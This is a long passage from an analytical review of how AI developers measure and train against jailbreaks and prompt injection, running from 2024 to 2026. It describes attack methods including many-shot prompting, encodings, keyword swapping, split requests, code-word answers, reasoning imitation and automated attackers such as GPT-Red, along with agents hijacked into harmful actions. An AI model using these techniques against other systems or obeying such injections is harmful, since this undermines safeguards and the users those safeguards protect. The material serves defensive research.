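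In the controlled pair, however, safe completion was slightly less safe than refusal training on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, and their other results give this some support. The automated grader rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

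Yuan and colleagues present the change as a response to dual-use requests and to the over-refusal that comes from blocking whole subjects, such as virology. Jailbreaks don't appear to have been the main reason. The paper mentions them mainly when discussing earlier research, noting that attackers often pose as students or security researchers and then press for practical details. The main experiments use safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and questions about biology, with no separate jailbreak test.

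A jailbreak can be hard to distinguish from a dual-use request. Someone who hides a harmful purpose behind neutral wording is writing a simple jailbreak, but someone with no harmful purpose might send exactly the same text. Because the model can't tell the two apart, answering dual-use requests more safely also makes its answers to these jailbreaks safer. Safe completion may therefore be a useful defence against this kind of attack, even if OpenAI didn't develop it for that purpose.

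### Tests drawn from ChatGPT traffic

By 2024 OpenAI was using ChatGPT users' attacks to test new models. The *o1 System Card* lists four sets of jailbreaks:

- jailbreaks "identified in production ChatGPT data"
- publicly known jailbreaks, applied to requests from OpenAI's standard safety test
- jailbreaks written by human red-teamers
- StrongREJECT

In 2023, OpenAI's Sandhini Agarwal said that the team added the jailbreaks it found to its "training and testing data". The first item on the list confirms in writing that OpenAI used such jailbreaks for testing, but the card describes them only as a test, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI also trained on them. If OpenAI did train o1 on jailbreaks from the same conversations, a good score on this test would be weaker evidence of how well o1 handles new ones.

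The jailbreak section of the o3 system card lists only two tests, the red-teamers' jailbreaks and StrongREJECT. Both o3 and o1 gave safe responses at least 97% of the time on each, so the tests could show little further progress.

Scores from different system cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. On the standard refusal test, o1 answered 93% of the harmless prompts according to its own card, but 86% according to the o3 card. The model may have changed, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, or the test may have changed.

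Yuan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 on the same sample of about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single difference between the two products, and the sample wasn't limited to jailbreaks.

OpenAI's later system cards use Production Benchmarks, made of difficult conversations that represent real ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to the GPT-5.1 card. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI notes that it introduced them because models were already doing so well on the older tests. The GPT-5.1 card also includes an adapted version of StrongREJECT that inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests.

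OpenAI still used Production Benchmarks in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the safety evaluations. OpenAI ran these tests without filters or other system-level safeguards, so they measure the model's own behaviour. But the system card doesn't separate results for jailbreaks from those for other difficult conversations, and Astra's fixed jailbreak tests use prompts written by attacker models. The *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI reruns jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing to check that they don't work on Astra.

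Rerunning old attacks is useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned, but it's a poor way to compare two models. Zvi Mowshowitz made this objection to the o1 results in *On Deliberative Alignment*. Mowshowitz thought a model could detect most jailbreaks by reasoning about what the user was really asking, but pointed out that the tests used jailbreaks designed against models that didn't reason this way. New attacks aimed at the chain of thought might do better.

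Testing a new model only on attacks that beat an older one can greatly exaggerate its improvement. If 100 of 1,000 attacks work on the old model and a largely different 100 work on the new one, the two models are equally robust across the full set. On just the 100 attacks that beat the old model, however, the old model resists none and the new one might resist 90. Production Benchmarks can have the same bias because OpenAI built them around its existing models' failures.

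OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's fixed jailbreak tests are biased against earlier GPT models. It had instructed the attacking models to defeat those GPT models, so it expected the older models to score worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's new robustness training. These prompts help to check whether the training generalised, but they don't remove the bias, because the held-out attacker also targeted earlier models.

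The multi-turn test in the same card is fairer. Its attackers were also held out of training, and they adapt to each model's replies, so every model faces attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

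## Filters, bounties and rapid fixes, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI switched off Astra's filters for its safety evaluations, but ordinary users get Astra with the filters on. Since 2024, developers have put much of their work on jailbreaks into filters like these, partly because of an attack that Anthropic could delay with fine-tuning but could not stop.

### Very long prompts

By 2024 some chatbots could read prompts as long as several novels, and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers could exploit this length. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. Language models pick up patterns from examples in a prompt, and enough examples outweigh the safety training. The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

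The researchers found that its strength follows a power law. If P is the probability of a given harmful answer after n examples, then on average:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, α reflects how quickly extra examples help, and K sets a limit that no number of examples can overcome. In an invented case where K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5, the probability of the answer, P, is about 37% with 64 examples. If fine-tuning doubles C to 16, P falls to 14% with 64 examples but returns to 37% with 256. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to push α close to zero or raise K.

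Ordinary safety training made the many-shot attack need more examples, but each further example helped the attack as much as before. Anil and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, and got the same result with both supervised and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) concluded that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

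Changing the prompt before the model read it worked better. In one test with 205 examples, a warning placed before and after the user's text cut attack success from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals instead of the warning cut it only to 54%. The researchers had not yet measured whether the warning made the model less useful for ordinary work.

Fine-tuning may be more effective than this suggests. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 4,000 conversations, some of which contained attacks followed by a proper refusal. After training, the longest attacks they tested almost never succeeded, and the model also refused fewer harmless requests. Stripping the user's text of the markers that separate speakers helped further.

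The difference may come from the length of the training attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model on attacks with up to 65 examples and tested it with up to 48, so the training covered the lengths used in the tests. Even so, they estimated that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples on one set of questions.

### Filters trained from a written list

In Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) say that the company turned to filters because of the limits of fine-tuning on red-team attacks. They describe this training as common practice for models such as Claude and Llama 3, but say that it left models open to several universal jailbreaks, including very long prompts and Zou and colleagues' automatic search. In their own early experiments, training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for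 example from text to code, though they give no figures.

The new filters start from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. Anthropic turns the list into filters in four steps:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes requests across all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
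2. Software and other models rewrite this material in many styles, including translations, paraphrases and the styles of known jailbreaks.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
4. The researchers fine-tune two classifiers on the results, along with a pool of harmless requests from contractors.

One classifier checks the user's prompt. The other estimates, after each token of the chatbot's answer, how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if that estimate crosses a threshold. Known jailbreaks influence these filters mostly by giving a model styles and descriptions to imitate, much as WildJailbreak used tactics from users' messages.

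### An invited bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them took an active part. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours on this, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

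None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The best attempts mostly exploited the grading, for instance by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless, or by producing answers so long that they happened to include some of the expected terms.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. A chatbot that refused this often couldn't be sold, so the bounty shows that filters can be very hard to beat when over-refusal doesn't matter.

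The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, 14% against the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Safety training probably made little difference because testers had often softened their questions to get past the filters.

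A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. It cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% on automated tests about chemical weapons, which included techniques absent from the training data. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, though refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. It also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

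In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

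The winning methods included encodings, role-play, prompt injection and swapping harmful keywords for innocent ones. Wei and colleagues had described or tested several of these in 2023. The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

### What the 2026 version changed

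Anthropic said it would use the results of the challenge to improve later versions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which addresses two weaknesses. Attackers could split a request into pieces scattered through harmless material and have the model reassemble it, so the prompt classifier did not detect it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the answer classifier could not interpret because it did not receive the prompt.

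Swapped keywords had also worked in the public challenge. The paper attributes the discoveries to "additional testing" and doesn't mention the challenge, so the link is plausible but unproven.

Such attacks often make the model worse at the task. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore get poor advice, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

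The main repair was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This cost 50% more to run, so the researchers put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final version, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the chatbot produces anyway. It costs almost nothing and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those cases the system combines both scores:

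final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The table counts "high-risk" attacks, meaning those that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Real traffic refused | Filter cost (older design = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
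| Classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier in front | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in cost is enormous. The gain in robustness is less certain for the final version alone. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 high-risk attacks, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is firmer evidence. (The versions guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments along the way.)

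Cunningham and colleagues highlight a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a separate measurement in the earlier paper. The table has a fairer comparison, in which refusals fell much less, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, but a bounty only measures what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

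Real attacks also seem to have entered the filters' training data. The researchers evaluated the probe on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other red-teamers' work had been.

### Retraining a filter from one example

A developer can also wait for an attack to succeed and then block it quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024) on six kinds of jailbreak, including encodings, very long prompts and gradual escalation. After seeing a successful attack, they had a language model summarise how it worked and write up to 1,000 variants for each kind of jailbreak, aimed at other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned an input filter on the original attack, the variants and harmless prompts from WildChat, and set its threshold to keep refusals at about their previous level.

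With one example of each kind of attack, the best method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not seen more than 15-fold. For instance, the filter was trained on attacks in two encodings and tested on a third, Morse code. Every test attack still belonged to one of the six known families, so the 15-fold figure does not show how well the filter would handle attacks outside them.

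Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the variants. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the filter trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of variants.

Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it could not block it. They also acknowledged that the approach suits attacks that need many exchanges to do harm. A repair after the first success comes too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

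This repair does not change the chatbot's weights. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo against past-tense requests, some mixes of data made it refuse far more harmless questions. A filter can also block harmless questions, but its developer can adjust the threshold or restore the old version without retraining the chatbot. However, the chatbot itself is no safer if an attacker gets past the filter.

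### How jailbreaks reach developers

To fix weaknesses quickly, developers need to hear about attacks. In May 2025 Anthropic started another invitation-only bounty for the classifiers on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says the company also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and public forums, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats. This gives publicly posted attacks an official route to Anthropic, though the company doesn't promise to train on them.

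Developers also ask outside groups to attack models before release. The testing organisation FAR.AI reports in a newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), that it got past all of GPT-5's real-time safeguards and that OpenAI fixed the problem before release. It also found serious weaknesses in Claude Opus 4's safeguards and worked with Anthropic on them. The newsletter doesn't describe the repairs, which may have changed the filters, the models or both.

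OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) separates filtering from model training more clearly. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved the filters by adding classifiers that read the model's activations and extending coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. For Astra, it also trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably.

OpenAI also has a round-the-clock programme for responding to new jailbreaks. It reruns old jailbreaks as regression tests, but doesn't specify which layer has to stop the attack. If a filter is enough to pass the test, a pass isn't evidence that the attack changed the model's training.

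People outside these programmes have fewer options for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the argument reflects both the experience and the interests of testers.

They found concrete reporting routes only at OpenAI and Anthropic. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require researchers to join a bounty and sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can report without signing a confidentiality agreement and can publish after agreeing on the timing. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Barton-Cooper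 emailed xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automatic reply.

Google has defended its position by saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, since Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can be repaired quickly, while teaching a model to refuse a new kind of request without refusing harmless ones is slower and less predictable.

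Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish how they grade them and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. In the longer term, they propose an independent body that would receive jailbreaks, alert every affected company and publish how long fixes take. Under the present agreements, a tester who knows that an attack worked and later stopped working may be unable to publish either fact.

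## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, 2025 to 2026

Bounties and outside testers supply attacks a few at a time, which can be enough to repair a filter but provides little data for training a model. In 2025 and 2026, Google DeepMind and OpenAI trained models on far more attacks, written by other models. They concentrated on indirect prompt injection because chatbots were becoming agents that read emails and web pages and act for the user. Success is also easier to define for these attacks than for jailbreaks, because the agent either sends the private data to the attacker or doesn't.

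### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini with emails and calendar entries containing instructions to send private data, such as the user's passport number, to an attacker. Refusal training gives little protection against these attacks because the instructions resemble legitimate ones.

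The researchers found their first successful attacks by hand. But new versions of Gemini arrived too quickly for people to keep testing them, and chance affected whether an attack worked. The researchers also expected a model trained on a limited set of handwritten attacks to remain vulnerable to others. They automated the work in four ways:

- **Actor-critic:** one model writes an injection, Gemini's output probabilities show how close it came to working, and another model suggests improvements.
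- **Beam search:** a program adds random tokens to a plain injection and keeps those that make success more likely.
- **TAP:** a model tries many variations and keeps the ones that bring Gemini's response closest to the exact command the attacker wants.
- **Linear generation:** a model reads attacks that have already worked and adapts them to new situations, which yields many thousands of examples.

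The attacker didn't know the private data or the earlier conversation, so an attack had to work across many conversations. In every setting, at least one of the first three methods found an attack that worked on more than 70% of test conversations against Gemini 2.0 without defences. Building a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

To make training data for Gemini 2.5, the researchers generated varied conversations and inserted successful attacks into them. To get a good response to each attack, they added a warning about private information after the attacker's text and kept only the responses in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples, without the warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

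The table gives the success rates of new attacks that the researchers optimised against each model. The training data included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
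| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Gemini 2.5 resisted random strings very well, even through the calendar tool, but TAP's ordinary-language attacks through that tool still nearly always worked. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability partly offset the effect of the training, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The two versions differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of the training.

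The researchers had first tried a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. Those attacks worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that if they had stopped there, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

A plain warning in the prompt was also more effective than the training in the hardest case, TAP through the calendar tool. The attack worked 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 with the warning, compared with 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without it and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5 with it. But the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, which gets in the way when a user wants to share some with a person they trust.

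### Browser agents

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning to train Claude on prompt injections hidden in simulated web pages. It rewarded Claude for recognising the malicious instructions and not following them. Anthropic didn't say who or what wrote the injections.

Anthropic's internal attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each setting. Without other safeguards, 8.0% of its attacks succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 13.8% on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan web content, cut the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 63%.

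By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on its browser agent across 129 scenarios with Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This result can't be credited to training alone, because Anthropic had also been expanding its other defences. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes probes that scan web content and warn Claude when they detect a likely attack.

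OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser, which OpenAI also trained to resist attacks. The attacker drafts a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The attacker can use this feedback to revise the draft several times before submitting a final attack. It has an advantage over real attackers because it can read reasoning that OpenAI hides from users.

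Perez, Huang and colleagues had trained attackers by reinforcement learning in 2022, but those attackers only had to provoke a bad reply. OpenAI's attacker could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps. In one case, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office message, but an email the attacker had planted made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like these and gave it to all Atlas users. It says its automated red-teaming found a new class of injections, which prompted the update. This is an unusually clear link between a type of attack and a change in a commercial model's weights, but the attacker was OpenAI's own model. The post doesn't give success rates before and after the update.

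### How GPT-Red trains

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger system of this kind in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers thought it necessary because models trained against existing collections of attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Developers commonly reward models for resisting attacks from human red-teamers, prompted language models and real-world use, but these collections are limited in size, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

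The researchers also describe training on attacks from real traffic as common practice among developers. They cite work from OpenAI and Anthropic but don't say which attacks were used or how many.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It has a command line, where it can write attacks and programs that generate them, and a tool for testing drafts on the defender. The tool returns the defender's response, often with token probabilities. In an early experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack based on earlier results worked better than the same number of independent attempts.

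GPT-Red and its opponents learn through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. This puts the two steps of the min-max formula, searching for attacks and then learning to resist them, into one process. Each round of prompt injection training works as follows:

1. The program picks a defender and a task, such as answering a question with the help of a web search.
2. It chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as one search result, and gives GPT-Red a goal. The goal might be to make the defender leak an access key.
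3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and submits one.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. If it isn't, the reward is zero.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. The program scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates both models.

The rewards for this kind of task depend on whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.

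| Outcome of a valid attack | Attacker rewarded? | Defender rewarded? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The defender carries out the attacker's goal | Yes | No |
| The defender ignores the attack and finishes the user's task | No | Yes |
| The defender ignores the attack but abandons the task | No | No |

The last row discourages over-refusal. A defender that stopped work whenever it saw anything suspicious would be safe from attack but would earn nothing.

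The validity checks keep the attacker realistic. A criminal might control one web page but not the search engine, so GPT-Red is allowed to change only a single tool response or a few unprotected files. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. Programs and language models enforce these rules.

Some trivial wins are harder to prevent. In one training task on direct injections, the defender's instructions banned emoji and other symbols. An attacking model won by asking for a reply in Chinese, because the grader counted Chinese characters as a violation. That win came from a badly written grader and is weak evidence of how the defending model would handle a real attack.

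The researchers also varied the defenders. Attackers trained against one defender often ended up using a narrow set of tricks. When an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one of them often failed on others, which suggests that it was exploiting weaknesses specific to each model. The final version trained against a range of OpenAI's models, up to and including GPT-5.5.

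Jailbreaks have their own training environments because answers can be more or less harmful. The attacker tries to get forbidden help from the defender over one or more turns. A rubric scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is trained to raise this score, and the defender is trained to lower it by refusing or giving a safe partial answer.

Two more filters apply here. One rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden material and only asks the chatbot to translate or reword it, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

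Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as OpenAI had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run. Jailbreaks, attacks through images and attacks over several turns each got a smaller share of that training than text-based prompt injection.

### Does self-play help?

Wallace and colleagues tested this in smaller experiments, using tasks in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model that never changed, the same kind of model that could also test its drafts, and an attacker trained by self-play. On held-out tests, the defender trained by self-play became more robust than the other two, and improved faster.

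The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training, because the defender learned to resist one strategy and the attacker then found another. Later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender, so the attacker wasn't just forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender, but it did worse against others and was more likely to repeat a single strategy.

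These experiments support self-play as a way to train against prompt injection. They don't test it on jailbreaks.

### GPT-Red and human attackers

OpenAI's main comparison of GPT-Red with human red-teamers used recreated scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%, according to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper.

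Training accounts for only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red could also test drafts, and did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at red-teaming in general, since people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that it hasn't.

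On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 progressed at a similar pace through the easy ones. GPT-Red then kept finding new attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 by posing as a trusted administrator. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

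### Training GPT-5.6

For months, OpenAI had been using earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its products. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI generated prompt injections with the finished GPT-Red and added them to the model's reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't mention adding jailbreaks.

Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each area of use, and every task that involved an agent writing software, out of the training data and used them as tests. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the test where it did best.

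In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts worked on GPT-5.6. After correcting one grading error, the researchers found that none of the competition's human-written attacks worked. Resistance improved most against text that imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as part of it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

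OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's own training had ended before it could include attacks on GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably do better, which is the premise of self-play.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks much less impressive on an outside benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan results for indirect injections. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, barely below the 20.8% on GPT-5.5. The rate for Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%.

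GPT-5.5 had already been trained with earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the difference between these two models probably doesn't reflect the whole benefit. But OpenAI's own tests showed each new release becoming more robust, while this benchmark shows almost no change. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than prompt injection in general.

OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests by default, but the announcement doesn't give figures for over-refusal.

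### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injections on its internal test rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about eighteen, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

This time the outside test agrees on the direction. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. (Sol had scored 20.0% in the results quoted in July, so the test must have changed in some way, and Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared with the earlier 2.0% for Opus 5.)

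OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, and credits the improvement to "new training techniques". The company also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk.

The cybersecurity figure probably comes from Astra's fixed jailbreak tests or similar ones. Astra's tests are biased against earlier GPT models, so part of the rise may reflect the choice of test. Astra's better result on the multi-turn test suggests that much of the improvement is real.

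OpenAI doesn't describe the new techniques. But it held one attacking model out of training to use in tests, which implies that it trained Astra on jailbreaks from other attacking models. GPT-Red was probably one of them, since OpenAI names it as a source of test prompts. In the system card, OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks it used in training or whether any began with a user's jailbreak.

### What people still contribute

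People still set the attacking models' goals. OpenAI's researchers choose the goals, the tasks and the places where GPT-Red may insert text, and it learns only within those limits. Many of the tasks come from OpenAI's ordinary training, so an attack might interrupt a coding job or a search through documents. DeepMind based its email scenario on early internal tests and on attacks that outside researchers had made public, so real attacks can shape training even when their text never enters the data.

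Attacks written by people are also useful for testing because they don't follow the same patterns as the attacker used in training. Wallace and colleagues used human attacks from the 2025 competition and from the game Tensor Trust as tests. Such collections go out of date, though. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack from late 2025, but attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark still succeeded against it about a fifth of the time.

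It is less clear whether people or automated attackers are better at inventing new tactics. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI reported that its Atlas attacker had found strategies absent from its human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. Both claims could be true of the systems each company had at the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the attack that imitates a model's reasoning, but academic researchers found it independently at about the same time.

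Tactics devised by people can also enter a model's training through an automated attacker. OpenAI says it can have its automated attacker imitate techniques observed in real attacks on Atlas, then train against the results. GPT-Red is easy to steer with a few examples or general advice, so one user's idea could produce many training attacks. OpenAI hasn't published an example of this, and outsiders would struggle to recognise the original attack in the data.

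Outside testers can notice when a new model has become worse at refusing. In October 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with the system-level classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, though earlier models tested the same way had refused more often (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Anthropic found a milder problem in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

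SecureBio reported its findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The new variant refused every request on the test. SecureBio says the variants it assessed share the same underlying model but have different safeguards, so OpenAI may have fixed the problem without retraining the model.

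## Which attacks improve training and how hard models now are to break, 2026

A developer with an automated attacker can collect more attacks than it wants to train on, and the obvious way to choose among them is to keep those that succeed most often. In 2019, Dinan and colleagues showed that messages that fooled a classifier were better training data than ordinary insults, but they didn't compare more successful attacks with less successful ones.

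### Do the most successful attacks help most?

In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare ten types of attack, including role-play, text encodings, past-tense rewording and strings found by automatic search. They measure the value of a set of attacks by how safe a model becomes when a developer builds a defence from it.

The value of an attack depends on which others the developer already has. Suppose two attacks each raise a safety score by 0.4 when used alone but by only 0.5 together, because they mostly expose the same weakness. Whichever comes first adds 0.4, and the second adds 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives each attack a credit of 0.25, and these credits add up to the pair's total gain of 0.5.

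This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. For n attacks, the credit of attack i is:

credit(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(attacks before i, plus i) − v(attacks before i)]

Here v is the value of a set of attacks, and the sum runs over all n! orders in which a developer could add them.

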